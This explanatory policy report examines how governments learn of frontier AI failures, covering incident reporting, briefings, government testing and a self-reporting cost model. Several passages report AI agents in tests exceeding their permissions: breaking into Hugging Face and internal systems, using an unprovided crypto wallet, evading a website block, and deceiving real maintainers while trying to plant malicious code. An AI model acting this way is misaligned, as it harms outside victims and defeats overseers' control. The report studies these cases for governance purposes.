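# How governments learn of frontier AI failures, and whether being told changes what companies do

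## How a government finds out that an AI model has failed

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, describes them as the top tier of foundation models, which take very large amounts of data and computing power to build and serve many different applications. Its examples from March 2025 include Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3. Statutes usually define frontier models by the computing power used to train them. A small number of companies build these models, and governments in Europe, North America and elsewhere have begun to supervise them. To do so, governments need to know when a model fails, but the company that built it usually finds out first.

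A model misbehaves when it does something people haven't authorised, such as breaking into a server that nobody asked it to touch. Misuse is when a person uses a model to cause harm, such as by committing fraud. Misuse tends to leave a victim who can complain, while the only evidence of misbehaviour during a test may be a log file.

Much of the misbehaviour that became public in 2026 happened inside companies' own training runs and tests. In July, AI agents (programs that use software tools to carry out long tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI later traced the behaviour back more than two months, to its own research environment. Outsiders had no way of seeing two of the events in OpenAI's timeline: on 26 June, agents obtained administrator access to Artifactory, the company's internal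 store of software packages, and on 4 July their activity knocked the service out.

But a company may not have read the logs it holds. By October OpenAI's public incident page listed 19 cases, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026). Four of them dated from June, and OpenAI had discovered three of those only in August or September. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to buy something it needed for its task. In another, a model bypassed a block on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, and a second AI model grading the work did not consistently flag the breach. OpenAI is now reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, and according to Mint's *OpenAI Warns of Rogue AI Agents Targeting Over 100 Organisations*, the review is expected to take months.

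So months can pass between a failure and the developer's discovery of it. The notification lag is the further time between that discovery and the responsible authority learning of the failure. Legal deadlines shorten only the notification lag, because they run from when the developer becomes aware.

Developers know which safety problems came up during development and how their models did in internal evaluations, but much of this information stays undisclosed, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). This is usually called information asymmetry. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies a worse, circular version for models that a company uses only in-house. A regulator needs facts such as training compute and type of use to establish that the law covers a system, but it often cannot compel the company to disclose them until it has established that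 the law applies. New York addresses this by requiring large frontier developers to register, while California has no equivalent. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before any official knew that it existed.

### Five routes

A mandatory incident report is a notice that a developer must by law send to a public authority when a model has caused harm or, under some laws, nearly caused it. Because the developer writes the report, the authority gets the developer's version of events. The deadlines are fairly short. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, and the EU's AI Act allows between 2 and 15 days for high-risk systems, depending on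 the harm. For the most capable general-purpose models, a European code of practice allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 for other serious harm, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

The weakness of incident reporting is the threshold for what must be reported. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" requires harm that has already happened. California's definition of a "critical safety incident" mostly does too, with an exception for a model that deceives its developer to escape control in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Near misses, failures that could have caused serious harm but did not, mostly fall outside these definitions. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to swap tips on cheating, an episode that, as The Next Web points out,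 fits none of the European categories cleanly. A report also describes the accident but not the weeks of operation before it. Depending on the statute, the authority that receives the report may be able to do little more than file it, or it may be able to demand documents and eventually impose a fine.

Companies also brief officials voluntarily. The company picks the agency, the timing and the content, and it can report sooner and cover more than any statute requires, including near misses. OpenAI said in September that it was working with "dozens of government regulatory agencies worldwide", according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI acknowledges ‘wiki incident’, need for more transparency around unintended AI behaviour* (2026). But the company can also leave things out. OpenAI officials had known about the German wiki for weeks before journalists wrote about it. The Standard's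 *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports the company's explanation that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It is unclear whether OpenAI had told any regulator privately. A briefing also gives officials no new powers, so the company can decline to answer their follow-up questions.

Government officials can test models for failures themselves, ideally before public release. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does this in Britain but has no power to block a model, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does it in the United States under voluntary agreements. Testing gives officials first-hand evidence, which a company report cannot, and can do so before any harm occurs. They can then warn the developer and their own ministers. But they can only find faults in models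 they receive. OpenAI attributes the July break-in primarily to "a highly capable, internal-only research model", according to the table of contents of its technical report. A testing programme built around releases would have had no reason to examine that model.

Tips come from people the developer does not control, and victims can report very quickly. Hugging Face had already reported the intrusion to the FBI when OpenAI told it, on 20 July, that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Roughly ten days passed between the agents' escape from their test environment and OpenAI's realisation that the activity was its own, according to *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, a client note from the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. But victims see the damage rather than its cause, so Hugging Face's report presumably described a break-in by unknown people.

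Outside researchers exposed the German wiki. They counted more than 15,000 edits by AI agents, and about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026). Two days later, Fortune (2026) described further traces on a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher and on text-sharing sites where agents had exchanged more than 100 messages. Researchers working this way can find only what agents leave on the open internet. Officials may also learn of failures from the newspapers. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats press coverage as an early warning, not as a measure of how much harm there is.

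Employees can tell an authority what managers knew and when, which victims and researchers cannot. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect staff who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation, but this is a company commitment, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that public policy should provide clear whistleblower protections. Rivals have the expertise to recognise a failure and a commercial motive to report one, so an authority has to check their claims carefully. None of these informants can oblige a company to respond, but they can give an authority grounds to open an inquiry. Better automated monitoring will probably not make them redundant. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

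The remaining way is a formal demand, in which an authority uses legal powers to obtain facts or documents. When a regulator makes one, it is usually called a request for information (RFI). A formal demand can cover internal messages, test logs and budgets, and a company that refuses a lawful demand risks penalties or a court order. But the authority must already know enough to ask. On 4 August 2026, fifteen days after OpenAI had identified itself to Hugging Face, a group of state attorneys general (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion. Their account of the facts begins "Based on public reporting", and they warned of "decisive action". According to The Next Web, 15 states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence, which means keeping documents but not yet handing them over. A demand can also fail because it is too narrow, since a company may answer the question truthfully and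 reveal very little.

### How many countries have a working channel

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) gives the most detailed count. The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published it in November. It assesses 24 countries on 22 indicators, one of which is "Risk incident reporting and near-miss sharing mechanisms". Six countries are in the top two tiers, S and A, on that indicator, compared with 16 for monitoring risk signals.

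A country needs three things to reach tier A: an official channel for reporting AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a published record since January 2024 of an authority receiving or handling a specific incident. Tier S also requires a formal arrangement for sharing the information with other institutions or the public, plus either explicit coverage of near misses or an official response to an incident listed in a public database. Tier B requires only one of a reporting channel, a reporting duty or a sharing arrangement.

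Six countries therefore have all the basic parts in place at once. At least that many have a channel of some kind, and the number could be a good deal higher, but the assessment doesn't report it separately. It also doesn't report how many countries cover near misses, and the six can't be used as that figure because a country can reach even the top tier without covering them.

Several of the scoring rules matter for frontier models in particular:

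- The researchers used public evidence only, and they warn that failing to find an arrangement does not prove that a country lacks one.
- Their cut-off was 31 August 2026, before most of that autumn's disclosures.
- They credit EU law to France, Germany and Italy separately, so one statute can help three countries up the scale, and they may count state laws towards a national result.
- A channel has to address AI specifically, which rules out ordinary cybercrime reporting, the very route that Hugging Face used. It does not have to address frontier models.

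The report's contributors also include people from companies that develop AI, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. Readers can at least check the method, because the criteria are published.

Other studies give different counts of mandatory reporting schemes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds no duty to report serious incidents from general-purpose AI in eight of the twenty: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. That implies the other twelve have some provision. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists only a few mandatory schemes as of May 2026, including the EU's and, from 2027, New York's. The two papers probably differ on what counts as an AI-specific duty. The twenty-jurisdiction study also finds that none of the twenty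 requires anyone to combine reports across developers, so if the same fault appeared in three companies' models, no authority would be responsible for noticing.

People in the field see this as a gap. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and research, who ranked information and incident sharing second among possible security measures for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness. Some of its authors work for firms that sell AI testing and monitoring, an interest they disclose.

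### Judging what a company does next

A government may learn of a failure and nothing much may come of it. To compare cases, it helps to sort a company's response by what it costs:

1. **A statement.** The company acknowledges the failure or promises to do better.
2. **A changed procedure.** It tests, monitors, restricts access or reports differently from before.
3. **Money or compute moved.** It takes staff, funds or computing power away from other work and spends them on safety.
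4. **A release delayed or cancelled.** It gives up revenue and perhaps its lead over competitors.

OpenAI's remark on 5 September that its disclosure practices "need to expand" was a statement. On 16 September it published a framework for tracking and disclosing misbehaviour, together with six reports, which counts as a changed procedure. The review of 50 petabytes must cost a good deal, but it belongs on the third step only if there is evidence of what OpenAI took from other work to fund it. Outsiders can easily see statements and release dates but rarely budgets, so evidence will tend to be scarcest for the third step.

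Even a clear outcome doesn't show what caused it, because nobody can observe what the company would have done if the government had never heard of the failure. By the time the September framework appeared, OpenAI was in touch with regulators, state attorneys general had written their letter, and Reuters had exposed the wiki episode. Dario Amodei, who heads the rival company Anthropic, had proposed a slowdown the weekend before. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* adds a commercial motive, which was to prepare for a stock market listing that OpenAI had delayed. Any of these could have produced the framework, and several probably contributed.

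Sometimes the failure itself is enough. On 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI had rebuilt Artifactory, revoked the agents' credentials and tightened access. Its own service had been down since the 4th, which is reason enough for any company to act. If an official had happened to receive a briefing on the 7th, the repair would have looked like a response to it. (It did not hold, incidentally: the agents regained internet access the same day.)

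A study of what happened after each notification could also miss a real effect, because a duty to report might make a company more careful before anything goes wrong.

Some evidence can help show whether a company changed because an authority was told of a failure. If the change began before the authority knew, telling it could not have been the cause. Telling it is a more likely cause if the change matches an unusual request the authority made. Comparing similar failures at one company also helps, when outsiders learned of some and not others. The Standard reports that OpenAI acknowledged certain incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties had made them public. This is decent evidence that exposure affected when OpenAI spoke, but it is not evidence about the effect of privately notifying a government. The incidents that outsiders found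 may also have been the hardest for OpenAI to ignore.

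## The argument that being told matters more than having rules

Some people think governments should make sure they hear about AI failures before they worry about binding rules. This wider policy argument includes the question of whether privately telling a government about a failure changes what a company does. The argument has a weak version and a strong version, which are easy to confuse.

The weak version of the argument is that a government without good information will write bad rules. It might set a threshold in the wrong place, for example, or regulate last year's technology. The strong version is that a government that hears about problems early can get companies to change their behaviour without binding rules. Someone who accepts only the weak version may still want strict regulation once the government has that information, but if the strong version is true, much of that regulation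 may be unnecessary.

### Who makes which claim

The weak claim is common. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), by Jess Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Jack Clark, then at Anthropic, predicted that if governments didn't learn to measure AI for themselves, new systems would surprise policymakers and lead to "hurried, imprecise, and uninformed lawmaking". *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) cites early drafts of the EU's AI Act, which did not address foundation models, as an example of regulators being behind.

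A newer example is the policy framework that OpenAI put to policymakers in 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says the framework covers pre-emption, meaning that federal law would override state law, in far more detail than how to measure risk or who would assess it. The obligations depend on those methods and assessors, most of which don't exist yet. A legislature could pass such a framework now and still be unable to tell whether a company was complying.

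None of these writers says outright that being told matters more than having rules. Whittlestone and Clark come nearest when they write that monitoring would let governments intervene "with a lighter touch than regulation". Their best example is Gender Shades, a 2018 research project which found that commercial computer vision systems from five companies performed inconsistently for people of different genders and skin types. IBM, one of the five, updated its systems in response to reduce the bias. Whittlestone and Clark also suggest that governments publish rankings of AI systems so that companies compete to do well on them. But in the same passage they say that monitoring would help governments regulate faster, so they don't see it as a replacement for rules.

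Whittlestone and Clark also do not rely on companies telling governments things, apart from a brief mention of confidential sharing about security threats. They want officials to test systems on the market, and they say they do not want more access to company information than an ordinary customer has. Gender Shades is some evidence that public criticism can change a product, but not that a private briefing can.

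Kolt and colleagues partly support the strong claim. They argue that reporting could itself push developers towards safer practice, because a developer that has to show its test results to outsiders will find it harder to cut corners. However, their example is itself a binding rule, a regulation that requires developers to report but doesn't require their models to be safe. They also describe voluntary reporting, which could exist with or without regulation. Two of the authors worked at Google DeepMind and Kolt did his work on the paper there, so people at a company that would have to file such reports helped write the proposal.

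Wasil and colleagues make a narrower argument in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024). They want the US government to interview researchers at the top three to five developers regularly, perhaps every month, because they are often the first to notice a dangerous capability or an unexpected trend. Wasil and colleagues expect the interviews would let the government detect risks before they become imminent. They do not claim that the interviews would change what the developers do.

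The strong claim is therefore better understood as a hypothesis that these arguments suggest than as anybody's stated position.

### Why early information might be enough

Four premises support it, and they are not equally good.

The argument starts from the fact that AI developers know more about their models than governments do. Bommasani and colleagues cite the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on what they make public. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for efforts to reduce them, and 15% for a model's effects once people are using it. A government that reads only published documents misses most of this information. That is a good reason to want more of it, but it doesn't show that having it is enough.

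Another reason is speed, since passing a law can take years, while an official can ring a company the same afternoon. Bommasani and colleagues note that Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, but the US government did not require seat belts in all new cars until 1968. They think AI moves far too quickly for such a delay. But officials also need time to learn enough to use what a company tells them. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, expect it to take years to build institutions that can govern very powerful AI, and conclude that governments must start before the technology arrives. They also assume that some government oversight will be necessary, so they see the pace of AI as a reason to prepare for regulation early rather than do without it.

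The strongest of the four premises, in many cases, is that reporting gives other companies early warning. Different developers' models often share weaknesses. For example, a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) that works on one language model often works on others. A developer that hears about a rival's failure therefore has its own reasons to check for the same fault, without being forced to. To encourage sharing, Kolt and colleagues propose a reciprocity rule, under which only developers that contribute safety information receive it. These developers would learn about each other's incidents and safeguards, but only governments would receive details of architecture and training. The drawback is that a developer that refuses to take part gets no warnings, even though it may well be the one that most needs them.

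In return, governments could also share classified threat intelligence with AI companies, one of the measures that Gekker and colleagues' experts favoured.

The last premise is that companies will disclose more if they trust that they won't suffer for it. Kolt and colleagues list reasons companies hold back, including trade secrets, reputation, legal liability and the fear of being the only one to disclose. They add that a legal duty to disclose safety tests might lead some developers to test less rigorously. This seems to me the strongest argument for a voluntary channel, since a badly designed rule could stop developers from producing the information it was meant to obtain.

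Some of their remedies need no legislation. Developers could remove names from the reports that competitors see, or pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith. But a safe harbour, which protects a company from liability for what it reports, requires legislation.

### Trust but verify

Bommasani and colleagues sum up their approach as "trust but verify". They do not argue for or against any particular law. They reason that policymakers would be foolish to ignore developers, who understand their models better than anyone else. But developers also have a financial interest in how others see the risks, so someone independent has to check what they say.

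Their main evidence comes from tobacco and oil companies, which had expertise about the harms of their products but misled the public. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they funded public statements that stressed uncertainty. In 1968 a report for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, while the company told the public that such projections were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues say they don't assume AI companies have the same motives.

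To make checking possible, they recommend several things:

- **Protection for outside researchers.** Companies' terms of service often forbid safety research on their models. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a safe harbour for this work.
- **Protection for whistleblowers.** Existing laws mostly cover people who report illegal conduct. A company could break its own safety policy without breaking any law, so they suggest that legislators consider wider cover.
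- **Incident reports from more than one side.** Developers would have to report, and users could choose to.

Bommasani and colleagues also favour public disclosure over private disclosure in many cases, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to identify a harm. This differs from the strong claim, under which it would be enough for the government to know. The researchers expect companies to compete on safety when everyone can see and verify what they do, and a confidential briefing creates no such competition.

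Most of these measures need legislation too. A government could follow "trust but verify" without setting rules on how safe a model must be, but it would need rules on who may inspect AI companies and who may report what they know.

### The case against

Critics object that companies choose what to tell governments. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* reports that the US Department of Defense has signed contracts that treat AI companies as advisers on the risks of their own future models, so that the department can "avoid strategic surprise". Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that this was dubious and had dangerous implications. She pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing, and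 she questioned whether such companies were fit to help build guardrails.

Khlaaf's objection is about competence as much as honesty. Even an honest company can't brief anybody about what its agents are doing if it hasn't noticed. In August and September, for example, OpenAI discovered incidents that had happened in June.

Another objection is that officials who depend on a company's goodwill become lenient. This is usually called regulatory capture, which means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Even without bribery, staff who get nearly all their facts from companies will tend to adopt the companies' view of which risks are serious. They may also hesitate to criticise a company in public if they want it to keep talking to them or hope to work there one day. Whittlestone and Clark similarly warned that without government involvement in the standards that would put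 the EU's AI Act into practice, industry could end up judging its own work. This was partly why they wanted governments to have their own technical staff.

Capture is hard to detect because outsiders can't tell whether an agency is staying quiet because it is satisfied or to protect its access.

The most direct objection to the strong claim is that knowing about a problem changes nothing without the power to act on it. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars call disclosure that takes the place of real change "transparency washing", and several of their own historical cases fit the description. The US government knew about the danger of smoking by 1964 at the latest, when the Surgeon General formally linked it to lung cancer. But because the cigarette companies lobbied against anything stronger, the warning added to packets in 1966 was a single line saying that smoking "may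 be hazardous". The big financial consequences came in 1998, when the four largest manufacturers settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general.

Early internet security followed a similar pattern. Researchers warned in the 1970s that most operating systems were hard to secure. In 1988 a graduate student's runaway program, the Morris worm, compromised 5–10% of all machines on the internet within a day. A court convicted him, but many of the weaknesses were still there when the internet became a commercial network.

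These cases show that a government can know about a danger for a long time without much changing, but not that this is typical. When an official quietly raises a problem and a company fixes it, there may be no public record, so histories will tend to leave out these successes.

Bommasani and colleagues also offer the partial answer that an authority may already have the powers it needs. A consumer protection agency, for example, doesn't need a special AI statute to act against a deceptive product. If so, "without binding rules" rarely describes a real situation, because a company that briefs an official usually knows that some other law could apply. It is then hard to tell whether the company is responding to the briefing or to that law.

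Even an authority with powers needs staff to read the reports it receives. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering mandatory cyber incident reports would cost the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, billions of dollars over ten years.

### When a company will report itself

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) explain why a company would report its own failure, though their answer is about law enforcement in general.

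In their model, each firm decides whether to commit a harmful act, and it does so if the benefit is at least as large as the penalty it expects. The authority inspects each firm with probability p. An inspection always finds the truth, and a guilty firm pays a fine F, so a firm that commits the act and keeps quiet expects to lose pF on average. Kaplow and Shavell then let firms own up. A firm that reports itself pays a fixed charge r, and the authority leaves it out of the inspections. If the firm cares only about its average loss, it reports when

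r ≤ pF

For example, if a firm has a 10% chance of being caught and fined $10 million, it will report itself when the penalty for doing so is $1 million or less.

If the authority sets r equal to pF, a guilty firm expects to pay the same whether it reports itself or stays silent, so the same firms commit the act as before. But the authority needs fewer inspections. If 20 out of 100 firms commit the act, then without self-reporting the authority has to inspect about 10 of the 100 to keep p at 10%. With self-reporting, the 20 come forward and the authority inspects about 8 of the remaining 80. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because they swap an uncertain fine for a known charge.

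This is a problem for the strong claim, because reporting makes enforcement cheaper but only the fine and the chance of detection deter violations. Reporting does have an indirect benefit. If inspections are very expensive, an authority may do best to give up on enforcement unless firms can self-report, in which case it should always do some. But it must still inspect sometimes, because at p = 0 the expected fine is zero and no firm would pay anything to report.

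A voluntary channel for AI incidents works a little differently. The government charges nothing for a report, but reporting still costs the company something, which we can call C. It includes lawyers' time, the risk of a leak and whatever officials ask for afterwards. Staying silent can also cost more than a fine, because customers may leave if outsiders expose the failure. Let D be that damage, counting only what the company would have avoided by reporting, and let p be the chance that anybody at all exposes the failure. The company reports if

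C < p(F + D)

In this invented example, reporting costs $5 million, the fine for concealment is $1 million and exposure would do $20 million of damage. The company reports only if p is greater than 5 ÷ (1 + 20), or about 24%. The table, whose figures are also invented, shows what happens when one thing changes at a time.

| Situation | C | F | D | Company reports if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
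| Original example | $5m | $1m | $20m | 24% |
| No fine for silence | $5m | $0 | $20m | 25% |
| Much larger fine | $5m | $30m | $20m | 10% |
| One report in five leaks, at a cost of $20m | $9m | $1m | $20m | 43% |
| Officials ask for a delay that costs $10m | $15m | $1m | $20m | 71% |

Removing the fine hardly matters here, because reputation was doing nearly all the work. That is good news for the strong claim: a purely voluntary channel can produce reports. But it needs a credible chance of exposure. If p is zero, a company will report only if it gets something out of doing so, such as warnings about other developers' failures under Kolt and colleagues' reciprocity rule. (Some managers will report because they think it is right, of course, and the model ignores them.)

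The last row is more of a problem for the strong claim, which is that officials who hear about a failure can persuade a company to act on it. If they regularly persuade companies to do expensive things, companies will come to expect this, and C will go up. In the example, the company stays silent once a report costs more than $21 million, even if exposure is certain. A delay to an important model could easily cost more than that. So a voluntary channel will probably work better for failures that are cheap to fix, unless the chance of exposure and the damage from it are both large.

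Governments can raise p by testing models themselves, protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers, or holding the staff interviews that Wasil and colleagues propose. A manager who knows that one of the company's researchers will talk to an official next week has less reason to expect a secret to last. Interviews work less well if the company chooses which researcher attends.

The chance of exposure also varies widely between failures. Hugging Face could see that somebody had broken into its systems, so p was high from the start. When OpenAI's agents knocked out the company's internal software store a week earlier, p must have been close to zero. If companies weigh reports roughly this way, a voluntary channel will mostly bring in failures that outsiders would probably have found anyway, and miss many that happen entirely inside a company.

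## Government testing of models in Britain and the United States

Government testers can find some of the failures that a voluntary channel would miss. Britain's tester is UK AISI, a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American tester is CAISI, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By October 2026 CAISI's official name was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Neither body can force a company to hand over a model or to act on a result.

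### How the institutes get access

OpenAI and Anthropic signed voluntary agreements with CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in August 2024. The agreements promised access to new models before and after public release, according to Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). In return, NIST said, the institute and its British partner planned to give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. UK AISI has similar commitments from Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere as part of wider memoranda between those companies and the British government. Google DeepMind extended its partnership with UK AISI in December 2025, and Microsoft agreed to work with the institute in May 2026.

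The institutes can test open-weight models without an agreement with the developer, because anyone can download them. But the open models that UK AISI tested in 2026 performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Officials need the developer's consent to test the most capable models, especially before release.

Companies have given the institutes much more access than ordinary customers get. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes testing that began in May 2025. OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and versions of its models with certain guardrails removed. The testers could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for misuse, and OpenAI switched off the system that would normally ban their accounts. The two teams met about once a week.

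Anthropic's arrangements were similar. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company says it gave both institutes versions of its models with protections ranging from none to full, along with documents on how its safeguards worked and which weaknesses it already knew about. The teams were in touch daily at critical times. Officials could use the unprotected versions to measure what a model can do and the protected ones to check whether the safeguards hold.

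In 2025 the institutes left it to the companies to describe the findings and fixes. In 2026 UK AISI published its own detailed reports, including one that was awkward for OpenAI, so the agreements evidently don't prevent all unwelcome publication. It is unclear whether a company can delay a report or ask for changes.

Part of the American testing is now classified. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme to assess the cyber capabilities of AI models. The government asks participating developers to give it a qualifying model for up to 30 days before they release it to "trusted partners", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold, which is secret, and decides which models meet it. The White House completed the framework on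 3 August without publishing the document, the tests or a starting date, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether this testing changes anything.

### The fixes of 2025

The clearest evidence that a government finding led to a fix concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI had early access to it, but attacked the version that OpenAI had already released. In July 2025 its team found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to take control of the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because of other protections. It then found a way to bypass those protections about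 half the time, and told OpenAI immediately. OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day.

UK AISI tested whether people could get round the safeguards that stop OpenAI's models from helping with biological weapons. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports between May and the release of GPT-5 in August. Some led OpenAI to change the product, some to change how it enforced its policies, and some to further train its classifiers, the automated filters that look for dangerous requests and answers. OpenAI does not say how many reports led to no change.

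Anthropic gives a similar account of the classifiers protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Government testers found several ways past them, some before the models' release and some after. Anthropic patched one group of weaknesses. Another finding led it to redesign its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that particular attack. The redesign must have cost more than a patch, but Anthropic gives neither a cost nor a date.

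Officials have confirmed only the outline of these accounts. In *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, UK AISI says it had in-depth access, including to non-public tools and safeguard details, and refers readers to the companies' posts for the results. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credits CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" but cites the same posts. Both institutes therefore endorse the claim that their work led to improvements, but only OpenAI gives the figure of one business day. The institutes knew what they had reported and would probably not have endorsed a seriously false account, although they had a reason to favor this one because it made them look useful.

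Even so, there is good evidence that government testing led to changes. OpenAI fixed two specific flaws right after CAISI reported them, and nothing suggests that it knew about them before. The evidence is weaker for the general improvement in OpenAI's biological safeguards, because the company was also running other tests, which took more than 5,000 hours across three campaigns.

Neither company reports that a finding delayed a release. All of these findings concerned misuse, meaning what an attacker could do with or to the product. A company can often block a particular attack without changing the model, but repairing a model that does things nobody asked for is much harder.

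### Measuring how well models attack networks

Much of UK AISI's work in 2026 measured what models could do, and did not give developers a particular flaw to fix. It used cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an AI agent tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. The institute described that network as "small, weakly defended", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts in April. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did so in 2 of 10, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

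Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Zero Energy had stronger defences and no planted way in. The results came out on 1 December.

| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
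| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The median successful run cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives reasons to treat these figures with caution: the testers had disabled the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and a configuration error let the models reach internal systems sooner than the institute had intended. The simulation also left out the staff, cloud services and old equipment that real companies have.

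The results mainly led to advice for other organisations. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had helped review the range's design, told them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date and to patch weaknesses within hours. Its deputy technology chief, Peter Haigh, thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. Publication came about three months after GPT-6 Astra became available, too late to affect its release.

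Government testing was useful here because officials learned something about the danger and warned the people exposed to it. OpenAI did not have to do anything, so a count of company responses would not include this benefit.

### When the tested models went out of bounds

In December 2025 the UK government said that no model in UK AISI's tests had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour. That changed between 25 and 28 July 2026, while AISI was comparing two cyber ranges. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, with the developers' cyber classifiers switched off and the internet deliberately left open so that agents could download tools. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

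Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (about 21%) and 1 of Sol's 35 (about 3%). The five other models took none in their 44 runs. These percentages are a poor guide to how often the models would misbehave elsewhere, because the runs weren't independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

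In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and deceived real people while doing so. A human maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no resulting harm, though it says several cases came close to causing it. The institute accepts part of the blame because some task instructions wrongly implied that the agent could not succeed without leaving the permitted area, and nobody had explicitly told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. But some agents left the permitted area even when they had everything they needed to finish the task properly. According to the institute's technical report, as quoted by Willison, it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people.

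Here the government knew before the company did. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the runs within about an hour. OpenAI heard on 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026), which does not mention the company noticing anything itself. The six-day gap is longer than the European code gives a company to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The code doesn't apply to a British research institute, and UK AISI's staff were still reading through the runs, but the delay shows that even a government body may take time to pass on what it knows.

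OpenAI published its account the next day and promised to review how it handles outside testing, including when to allow internet access and how testers should report incidents. That promise did not in itself change its practice. UK AISI changed its own procedures more visibly. It promised tighter network controls and monitoring that could stop a run in progress, and on 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that UK AISI also ran the December tests with the internet off.

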